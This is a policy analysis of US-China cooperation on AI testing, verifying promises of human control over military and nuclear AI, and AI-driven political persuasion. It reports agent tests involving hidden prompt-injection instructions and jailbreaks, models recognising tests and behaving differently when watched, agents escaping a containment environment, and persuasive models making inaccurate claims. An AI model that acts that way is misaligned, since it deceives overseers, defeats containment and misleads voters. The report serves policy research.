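The gap was wider on a reading test. The United States scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3, mainly because the Americans had spent longer improving their instructions to the model. If the three countries had agreed to treat any model scoring above 75 as dangerous, Britain would have cleared this one and the other two would have reported it, even though all three were honest. A shared threshold is therefore of little use without shared methods. The three allies worked out why their scores differed by reading one another's code and records, which rivals would be more reluctant to do.

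The second exercise examined whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, had another model judge the answers and had people check its judgments. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Safeguards in other languages were mostly a little weaker than in English, and those against jailbreaking were the weakest. The testers also found that they had to adapt prompts to each culture, not just translate them literally. Mandarin and Cantonese were among the ten languages, so Chinese testers could have helped, and the work didn't involve state secrets.

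In the third exercise, AI agents received tasks such as submitting an application under a false identity, or reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send someone's data to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. Both agents are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI judges disagreed with human assessors in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, which is probably a more lasting problem. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human assessors. An American and a Chinese institute that each relied on its own judge model could therefore reach different verdicts on the same behaviour.

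In July 2026, twenty months after their first meeting, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first common guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers tests that a computer can mark automatically. It leaves out red teaming and tests of agents, of how a model tends to behave, and of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, which are the tests that matter most for AI incidents. Ten friendly governments needed twenty months for the easier part, so the United States and China will probably need longer.

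China has never been a member of the network, which left it out from the start, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), a commentary in a state newspaper, objected to such exclusion. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, partly to join these discussions, but it still had no seat in July 2026. China has meanwhile set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which any state can join, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

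American participation in the network is not entirely neutral either. NIST (2026) announced that the US testing centre, CAISI, would "advocate for U.S. interests" there. Admitting China might therefore bring the US-China rivalry into the network without producing much joint testing. A small exercise between Chinese testers and one or two members seems a more realistic start.

### Testing Chinese models without China

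The United States already tests Chinese models on its own. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 ordered CAISI to evaluate them, and the centre published its first assessment, of several DeepSeek models, that September. It found that the models trailed the best American ones and posed security risks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, said he hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Using findings this way would give Chinese officials a good reason not to hand over test results.

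In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had seen, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing such reports while the government carried out the new executive order. Any pause was short, because in July CAISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

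CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute ran that test together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The best American models gained full control about 20 times.

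The testers acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders and that they had estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the comparison is a better measure of those abilities than of what an ordinary customer could get from the models.

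Beijing does not seem to have publicly responded to the evaluations themselves, and its complaints have been about the accusation of copying. In the summer, after American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's commerce ministry called the accusations "a classic case of hegemonic behavior", according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In the same statement, the ministry asked Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI.

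China might nevertheless find it hard to accept the American centre as a partner. CAISI has since become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include assessing "adversary" systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

These evaluations suggest one way to start a joint test. Each side could supply an open model from its own country, as each supplied one of the two explosions in 1988, and nobody would need access to a closed model. Both sides could then run the same public benchmark on both models and compare code and records, as the Americans, British and Singaporeans did in 2024. The testers would learn almost nothing new about the models, but they would find out where their methods differ before those differences matter in a dispute.

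### The November announcement and who would carry it out

In his New York remarks of 10 November, reported by The Straits Times, Bessent also said the United States expected to exchange best practices with China "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He was speaking before the leaders met in Shenzhen, so this was only a hope. After the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. China appears to have made no matching promise about tests. Even on Bessent's account, the two countries would share only testing methods.

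Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, had suggested a similarly limited agenda at a Brookings discussion in October. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he thought engineers could discuss how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model and how to build test environments that would contain one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment meant to contain them, so both countries have a practical reason to improve containment. Lessons about containment also give a rival little military advantage.

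Asia Society doubts that either government has the right people to send, a problem it calls an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models, but it can't require a company to submit one or stop a release. The National Security Agency has more power, but it also attacks foreign networks, which makes it an awkward participant in early talks with China. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. CAISI may therefore struggle to make promises to a foreign government.

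China has no single agency that specialises in the risks of frontier models, although the Cyberspace Administration can require security assessments from developers. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the network's main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test them. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, so its engineers might be unwelcome in an official exchange.

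Engineers without formal power could usefully explain to each other how they test AI systems. But an agreed threshold would need someone who could make companies respect it, and access to the systems would need someone who could override objections from a company or a security agency. Neither country seems to have such a person in the talks yet.

### Why an honest test can still mislead

The difficulties of 2024 have persisted as models have improved. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per cent with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize, which runs the test, had verified the higher score.

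Both figures are valid. The higher one better shows what the model could do in skilled hands, while the lower one allows a fairer comparison between models. In a joint test, however, each government might prefer the figure that suited it. Washington could use the standard setup to argue that an American model was below a danger threshold, and Beijing could use the adapted one to argue that it was above. To avoid this, the two governments would have to agree on a setup before seeing any scores.

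A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In the network's third exercise, one agent invented personal details for a false identity, used them to apply for a social security number and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English with one agent and five with the other. An agent may behave worse in a test than in real use if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it thinks it is being watched.

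The second error is more worrying. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and misbehaves in 1 per cent of those, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks and unrecognised tests. Testers would measure a rate of 2.8 per cent (0.8 × 1 plus 0.2 × 10), less than a third of the true figure. Two governments using identical methods would agree on the same wrong figure. The experiment of 1988 offers no help here, because a nuclear bomb does not behave differently when foreign scientists measure it. Sheehan suggested this problem too as a subject for technical exchange, and it may be one of the better ones, since neither country has an interest in misjudging its own models.

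Tests of dangerous abilities are also risky to share. Questions that test whether a model can help make a pathogen also reveal which steps are difficult, and a developer who obtains them can train a model to pass. Canada's institute therefore recommends that testers publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Withholding the questions, however, prevents the other side from checking the test. Washington and Beijing might agree on the subject, the difficulty and the score of a human expert, and then each write their own questions. The American centre also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for using data without revealing it, though both governments would still have to trust the software.

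American nuclear laboratories offer a partial example. They have tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in top-secret conditions since April 2024. The government and the company then built a filter that recognises risky nuclear questions. Other developers are receiving the method through the Frontier Model Forum, but the questions stay secret. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers may be the easiest subject for the United States and China to start with, because neither wants third parties to acquire such weapons. Hacking would be a harder subject because each country suspects the other of hacking its networks.

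### Test standards for military systems

Militaries could try the same approach and share standards for testing autonomous vehicles without sharing the vehicles. At the Brookings event, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage and thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Horowitz and Scharre's older proposal for common test standards is consistent with his view.

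The most suitable standards would cover failures that nobody wants. They could specify how to test whether a drone stays inside its assigned area, what it does when it loses its radio link, and whether it mistakes a flare for an attack. A navy might simulate a thousand lost links in calm and rough seas and count how often a drone vessel did something unsafe. It could then tell its rival that it uses the standard, without disclosing the scores, the software or the vessel's design. The rival would learn that the navy takes the problem seriously, but not whether it has solved it.

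Rival states would find it harder to share realistic test conditions. The network's guidance advises testers to imitate the conditions in which people will use a system. For a weapon, those conditions depend on war plans, including the terrain and the kind of jamming an army expects. Rivals would therefore have to agree on generic conditions, and a drone that behaved well in those might still fail in a real crisis.

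A safety rule can help an enemy. If every drone returns to base when it loses its communications link, an opponent knows that jamming will send it home. A standard could require a safe response but let each military keep secret which one it chose, though a neighbour would then find the drone's behaviour harder to interpret. Militaries might instead publish the rules for peacetime patrols and keep separate settings for war. The neighbour would still have to trust that the peacetime setting was on, because no shared test could prove it.

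Rival states may find it easier to exchange tests of operators than tests of machines. Trainers could put false warnings into a simulator and count how often officers question them. Such training might have helped the crew of the *Vincennes* and the analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. Militaries could share the scenarios, which would reveal little about any weapon, and keep their scores private so that rivals don't learn whose officers trust their screens too much. The tests would also make the November understanding on human involvement somewhat more concrete, since an officer who approves whatever the software suggests is involved only formally.

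## Whether promises about military AI can be checked

When a navy tells its rivals how it tests its drones, they have to trust that it does what it says. Two promises about AI by American and Chinese leaders depend on the same kind of trust. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, by Bessent's account, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without a human. The leaders did not announce a way to check that either promise was being kept.

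### What the leaders said

Both governments published the 2024 promise. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both leaders saw a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese version, quoted in Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), is slightly sharper, calling for "human control, instead of AI". Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Experts from the two countries had laid the groundwork in five years of unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogue, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*.

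The promise covers only the decision. Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, imagines a fully automated chain of satellites, radars and software that produces a high-confidence recommendation for a national leader. The leader would still give the order, so the state would have kept its promise, but all the leader's information would have come from the machine. People also tend to defer to computers, a habit known as automation bias. American policy from 2022 is broader than the promise to China because it keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, though Lin finds it unclear whether such commitments extend to judging early warnings.

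Two Cold War false alarms suggest that the warning stage matters a great deal. In November 1979 a training tape got into a working American warning computer. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported the tape as a real attack, because a good training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. In September 1983 Soviet sensors registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, relied on what he knew about nuclear war rather than on the sensors. He reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, and he did not recommend retaliation.

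The 2026 understanding is known mainly from Bessent, who described it three ways in one television interview. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover every military decision SI makes. The last would cover only the start of a major operation, so software could run a campaign for weeks after a human had approved its launch.

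China has not publicly confirmed any of these versions. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it expresses Xi's view rather than an agreement, and it applies to all AI, civilian as well as military. Bessent may have made a general exchange sound firmer than it was. Or Xi may have agreed at the meeting, and his officials may have preferred not to publish a commitment with undefined terms. Nine days after the meeting, the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. ChinaTechNews.com reported that Bessent had said earlier that he expected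 the two countries to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Such an exchange could supply the missing details.

Russia has promised less than the United States or China. The United States, Britain, France and China, four of the five long-established nuclear powers, have said that humans should control nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), an account of a workshop held that February. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. If the dialogue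 takes place, it would be an obvious occasion to ask Russia for a similar statement on human control.

### What "major" and "involved" leave open

A government could judge whether an operation is major by the troops it needs, the people it is likely to kill or the reaction it may provoke. These tests can give opposite results. Lin describes an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. The attack might kill nobody and need only a few operators. But if the satellites also served nuclear forces, the country that lost them might think a nuclear strike was coming.

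Small operations can also add up. If an army's software sends out ten drones at a time, thirty times a day, no single launch looks major, but it will have sent out 2,100 drones in a week.

"Involved" is even looser. An officer might choose a target herself, approve one that software has proposed, or have twenty seconds to cancel an attack that will otherwise go ahead. Or she might have written the rules of engagement a month ago and be asleep when the software applies them. A lawyer could argue that a human was involved in every case. Some warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew would be too slow. If the software in such a gun counted as SI, using it would break Bessent's first version of the promise but probably not the other two.

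Diplomats and officials have tried more demanding phrases, such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon uses in its directive on autonomous weapons. Lin thinks these are better, even without firm definitions, because they direct attention to what the person is supposed to do.

A narrower promise would be clearer still. For example, the two governments could promise that a named officer will approve every attack on the other's nuclear forces, satellites or command centres. Brookings makes part of this case, arguing that the ban on AI starting a nuclear war should extend to conventional strikes on nuclear weapons. In October 1962 almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba, and Soviet commanders nearby had nuclear weapons they could have used in response. The 2024 promise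 would not cover an AI system ordering such strikes, but the 2026 understanding might, depending on what "major" means.

### Counting missiles and counting software

Promises about military AI would still be hard to check if they were worded better. Inspectors could check limits on missiles because a long-range missile takes years to build, needs a silo, a submarine or a large vehicle to launch it, and can be in only one place at a time. Under New START, each missile had its own identification number, and each side told the other where its missiles were. Each side could also use satellites to look for undeclared silos. An inspection team could pick a missile after arriving at a base and count its warheads, which stayed covered so that the inspectors would not learn how they worked.

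Software has none of these properties, and the number of copies an army holds is a poor measure of the danger. Whether a program advises an officer or acts without one may depend on a single setting that requires the officer's approval. One command post could therefore comply with the rule while another, with the same computers and staff and nearly the same code, breaks it.

Inspectors who can't visit every site can visit a random sample. If a country breaks a rule at 10 per cent of its sites, a single random visit has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 20 visits all find nothing is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 per cent. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

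1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

or about 88 per cent. The result depends heavily on how widespread the cheating is.

| Share of sites in breach | 5 visits | 20 visits | 50 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every breach they see, which is reasonable for a surplus missile but not for hidden code. If they recognised only one breach in five, their chance of finding a breach on each visit would fall from 10 to 2 per cent, and over 20 visits they would have only a 33 per cent chance of finding one.

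It also assumes that sites stay as they are until the inspectors arrive. Up to 36 hours can pass before a Vienna Document inspection, and in that time an army would struggle to hide a tank division but could easily change its software everywhere. A commander could make human approval compulsory for the visit and optional again the next morning. Even if nobody cheats, the 88 per cent figure applies only to the day of the visit, because an ordinary update a week later could change what the inspectors saw.

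Sampling is least useful for the nuclear promise, which a state could break with one system. The American nuclear command network includes more than 200 programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If one of them contained a forbidden automatic launch function, inspectors who examined 20 at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of picking that programme, and they might still not recognise the function.

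### Lin's case against verification

Lin, who once worked on arms control for the House Armed Services Committee, argues that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with highly intrusive inspections. He is thinking mainly of tools that would help a country strike first. For example, AI combined with better sensors might locate the submarines a rival relies on for retaliation, which would give the rival more reason to fear a surprise attack. To remove that fear, all the nuclear rivals would have to give up such tools together, and each would want to know that the others had done so.

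Lin sees no way for states to check whether others are keeping an agreement on military AI. Most work on AI is civilian and happens indoors, where satellites can't see it. Inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing unless they see the code it is running, and a determined cheat could disguise the purpose of that code. A state that joined such an agreement would also give up useful civilian and military abilities in return for a promise it couldn't check. He concludes that states should not rely on these agreements to make themselves safer.

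His case about code is even stronger than this passage suggests. He explains elsewhere in the article that people generally can't read the rules a machine-learning system has learned, because the system stores them as a vast set of numbers. So a cheat may not need to disguise anything. A navy could show inspectors every line of a program that tracks whales by sound, and they might still be unable to tell how well it would track submarines.

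The argument applies less well to the 2024 promise, which requires a person to make a decision rather than limiting what software can do. Engineers can build that requirement into equipment. They could, for example, route a launcher's firing signal through a switch that someone turns by hand, and an inspector could trace the wire. But the inspector could not prove that there was no second wire. A rival could therefore confirm that a human step exists without knowing whether every launch requires it.

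Lin may also set the standard too high when he asks for high confidence. Paul Nitze, who negotiated on nuclear arms for President Reagan, asked only that the United States be able to detect a militarily significant breach in time to respond. Verification could not meet that standard for a one-line change to a command program, because the change takes less time than any inspection. It might meet the standard for a secret automatic nuclear launch system, since many engineers would have to work on it for years and any of them might talk. Western analysts learned about Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, partly from people who had worked on it. But they learned about it in the early 1990s, years after it entered service, so leaks are a slow and unreliable form of verification.

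Inspectors could detect some later changes to a program without reading its code. A standard mathematical procedure turns a program into a short string of characters, often called its fingerprint, and almost any change to the program produces a different one. An inspector could record the fingerprint and compare it on the next visit. This would show whether the file had changed, but not whether the computer was running that file. To check that, both sides would have to trust a tamper-proof device inside a military computer, and each would suspect the other of using the device to spy. Armies also often update their software for good reasons, and every update would require a new fingerprint and might lead to a new dispute.

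Lin cites Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) on how hidden AI work is, but Baker's conclusion was more hopeful. He studied the record of nuclear inspections and found that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of checking large-scale AI development could fall to levels that nuclear inspectors had managed. The two conclusions are compatible because Baker was writing mostly about projects that use thousands of specialised chips, whereas a command program may need only a few.

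### Substitutes for inspecting code

The easiest substitute is published doctrine. Britain, for instance, has promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI. A rival can compare such statements with budgets, contracts and training manuals. If a government promised to keep two officers in every launch crew but ordered launch posts with no seats, a rival would have reason to doubt the promise. Doctrine could also define "major" and "involved", which would help the 2026 understanding more than any inspection could at present. But a government can always issue secret orders that differ from its published doctrine.

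Demonstrations would suit the nuclear promise better. Officers from one country could watch the other's launch crew receive a mock order, check it and carry it out on training equipment. They could also watch the crew refuse an order that lacked the right authority. The visitors would see that people had a real role, but not whether the actual system could bypass them. The host would have to hide its codes and timings, which an enemy could use to disrupt a launch.

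Exercises can test how people behave when a machine is wrong. A partial precedent dates from the end of 1999, when programmers feared that old computers would misread the year 2000. Russian officers joined American officers at an air force base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data over the New Year. Neither side inspected the other's code. If a screen in Russia had falsely shown an attack, the Russian officers in Colorado could have told Moscow what the American sensors had detected. American and Chinese officers could do something similar in an exercise by feeding a false AI warning into a simulator and watching how each other's staff questioned it.

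Observers in a command post could check compliance with the 2026 understanding by timing how long officers take to approve targets. If an officer approves 40 targets in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds each, the software is probably making most of the decisions. But an army could easily tell its officers to work more slowly while foreigners were watching. It might also refuse the visit, as cyber forces have done, to avoid showing how it fights.

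Records of who authorised what would be most useful after something had gone wrong. Suppose a Chinese drone sinks an American patrol boat. China could produce a log showing which officer approved the attack, when, and what information was on the officer's screen, or showing that nobody had approved it and the drone had malfunctioned. Each military could send the other a digital fingerprint of its whole log at the same hour every day to make later forgery harder. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the entries, but it would no longer match if someone changed them. The schedule would have to be fixed because sending fingerprints only on busy days would give away an attack. Entries could still be false when first written, and an officer's name would prove only that someone pressed a button, not that anyone thought about the decision. Records would be of little help with nuclear use because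 they would come too late.

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements is about chips and data centres. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could later compare the snapshots with the developer's records of the training run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of check, including security features in the chips, separate devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. They caution that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested.

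These methods work better for large facilities than for small ones. A large data centre may draw 100 megawatts, so its power lines and cooling equipment are difficult to hide. A single server with eight advanced chips draws about 10 kilowatts, one ten-thousandth as much, and fits in a cupboard. One server could be enough to run a program that ranks targets or interprets radar data. Monitoring data centres would do little to verify either the 2024 promise or the 2026 understanding. It would work better for other promises, such as a commitment not to train models above an agreed size, or to test them before release.

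Trade policy also makes checking harder. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips Washington allows them to buy, because China was trying to build its own. Checks built into American chips would not cover Chinese ones. The US Commerce Department had also just tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that a monitoring scheme would help enforce those limits.

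| Method | Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Humans in major operations (2026) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Some support | Some support, if it defines the terms | Secret orders may differ |
| Demonstrations | Best available | Little | There may be another route to a launch |
| Watched exercises | Some support, for handling false warnings | Best available in peacetime | Staff may behave differently in war |
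| Authorisation records | Little, since they come too late | Best available after an incident | A signature doesn't prove judgment |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Almost none | Almost none | Small military systems escape it |

Of the verification methods in this research, whistleblowing is the easiest to apply to military AI. The people who build and operate a command system know whether it can act without them, which cannot be learned from satellites or chips. But a soldier who revealed this to a foreign government would be committing a serious crime in either country.

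### What an unchecked promise is worth

A promise nobody can check may still influence the country that makes it. An official writing the requirements for a new command system can cite it when a contractor offers to remove a human step, and so can a general asked to approve the purchase. The Federation of American Scientists recommends putting human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine, and keeping AI out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. In early 2025, much of the American nuclear command system was too old to run modern AI, and its modernisation was at an early stage. If engineers now design the new system so that no order can leave without a human action, a later president who wanted to remove that step would need money, time and many people's cooperation.

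Training could matter as much as equipment. People who rely on a machine gradually lose the ability to work without it, a danger the workshop's participants also raised. An army that took its promise seriously would make officers practise judging warnings with the AI switched off.

Lin has doubts about agreements, but he thinks states can do a good deal by restraining themselves. He considers an AI application less risky if mistakes would do little harm, people have time to review the results and can check them against known facts, and the rest of the system can keep working when the AI fails. Software that predicts which missile parts will wear out meets most of these conditions, while software that picks targets during a battle meets few. A state that follows this advice becomes safer from its own errors whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't need to verify their behavior.

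States have more self-interest in keeping the 2024 promise than the 2026 understanding. Few leaders want a computer to start a nuclear war, and a state would gain little by secretly removing its president from the decision, unless it feared losing its leaders in a first strike. The temptation to cheat is greater in a conventional battle. If software can find and attack a target in two minutes and human approval adds three, an army that keeps the promise takes five minutes, while a rival that cheats takes two. Its generals will want to interpret "involved" as loosely as they can. The 2026 understanding therefore needs checking more than the 2024 promise, and it is also harder to check.

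In early 2025, there was little sign that the 2024 promise had changed American practice. Three months after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the 30 specialists at the workshop, including some from the government, knew of no process for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command. The workshop was unclassified, so secret rules may have existed, and three months is a short time for a military bureaucracy to change its practice. Outsiders know even less about what the Chinese military did in response to the promise.

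The effect on a rival is probably smaller. The workshop's participants worried that states would assume the worst about each other, for instance that an enemy had connected its early-warning system to an automatic launch. A promise alone will not remove that fear, but it gives American officials a reason to ask their Chinese counterparts how they keep a person in the decision, and the answers may be informative. A vague promise can also cause new disputes. If a Chinese air defence battery shot down an American aircraft with no human involved, Washington could sincerely call it a breach, and Beijing could sincerely reply that shooting down one aircraft was not a major operation.

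Purchases may provide the earliest evidence of whether the promises matter. The US military publishes many of its budget requests, and the Chinese military publishes some of its tenders. Analysts could search these documents for command software that requires an officer's approval and gives the officer enough time and information to refuse.

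## What AI has added to interference in elections

Biden, Trump and Xi have made promises about AI in nuclear weapons and military operations, but not in elections. A norm against AI-enabled interference, meaning a foreign state's covert use of AI to alter another country's election or other democratic process, would be new for them and would need a factual basis. AI can change people's political views in conversation, and foreign states use it in covert campaigns. Nobody has shown that it has changed the result of an election, though people often treat evidence of persuasion or covert use as evidence that it has.

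### What a conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI and persuasion, which ran in Britain from December 2024 to May 2025. In it, 76,977 adults each exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points towards the side they were arguing for.

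The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will sway voters by exploiting their personal data. In the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. The researchers also trained a small open model to persuade about as well as a version of GPT-4o, so a foreign intelligence service would not need an account with an American company to run such a model.

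*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested how talking to a chatbot affected support for real candidates. Before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects were about 10 points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, perhaps because people there had less settled views of the candidates.

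Chatbots were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). A conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the video lasted at most a minute and a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words.

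*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which set AI against professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage seems to come from speed. When the researchers made it write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

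The researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| British policies, 2024–25 | 9.4 points | 36–42% after a month, for one model |
| US election, 2024 | 1.5 to 3.9 points | About a third after more than a month |
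| Canadian and Polish elections, 2025 | About 10 points | About a third after more than a month |
| US policies, 2025 | 14 to 20 points | Not measured |
| AI against human experts, Britain | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since the fourth counts people who came to support a policy and the others measure movement on a scale. Researchers disagree about how much conversation matters. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither dialogue nor tailored messages persuaded people much more than a single generic message. The British experiment of 2024–25 also found that tailoring added little, but it found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word text. Its size makes it the better guide on this point, though its participants were all British adults taking an online survey.

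### From a survey to a campaign

These effects are large for political persuasion, but a real campaign would probably get much less from the same chatbot. The researchers paid people to take part, and participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Nobody from the other side argued with them afterwards. In the contest with human experts, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long discussing policy with a stranger. The studies also measured the effects in points on a scale, and someone can warm to a candidate and still vote against her.

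Suppose that each point of movement among 100 people changed one vote, which is a generous assumption. The winner of Poland's 2025 presidential runoff led by about 370,000 votes, so about 185,000 people would have had to switch sides to erase his lead. If a chatbot moved people by 10 points and a third of that lasted until polling day, a foreign state would have needed about 5.6 million conversations, in a country where about 21 million people voted. In Florida in 2000, the margin was 537 votes, so 269 people would have had to switch. Even with the smaller American effect of 3.9 points, that would have taken only about 21,000 conversations. In either election, a state that held the conversations in the last few days would have needed about a third as many, because the effect would have had little time to fade.

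A chatbot could affect the result of a very close election, but a foreign state would have to guess in advance which election would be that close and get voters to talk to the chatbot. Most of the operations that AI companies have exposed published articles, posts and comments instead, which is easier but less persuasive.

### What foreign states have done

AI companies now regularly report on the influence operations they find on their services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that used its Claude models. Anthropic rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six.

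| Operation | Whom Anthropic linked it to | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and online news in the Central African Republic | A Russian influence unit that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group | Category Four, with daily broadcasts |
| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | Three state-aligned propaganda institutions | Category Three |
| About 70 fake news sites for readers on six continents | A French advertising agency with unknown clients | Category Two |
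| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | Category Two |
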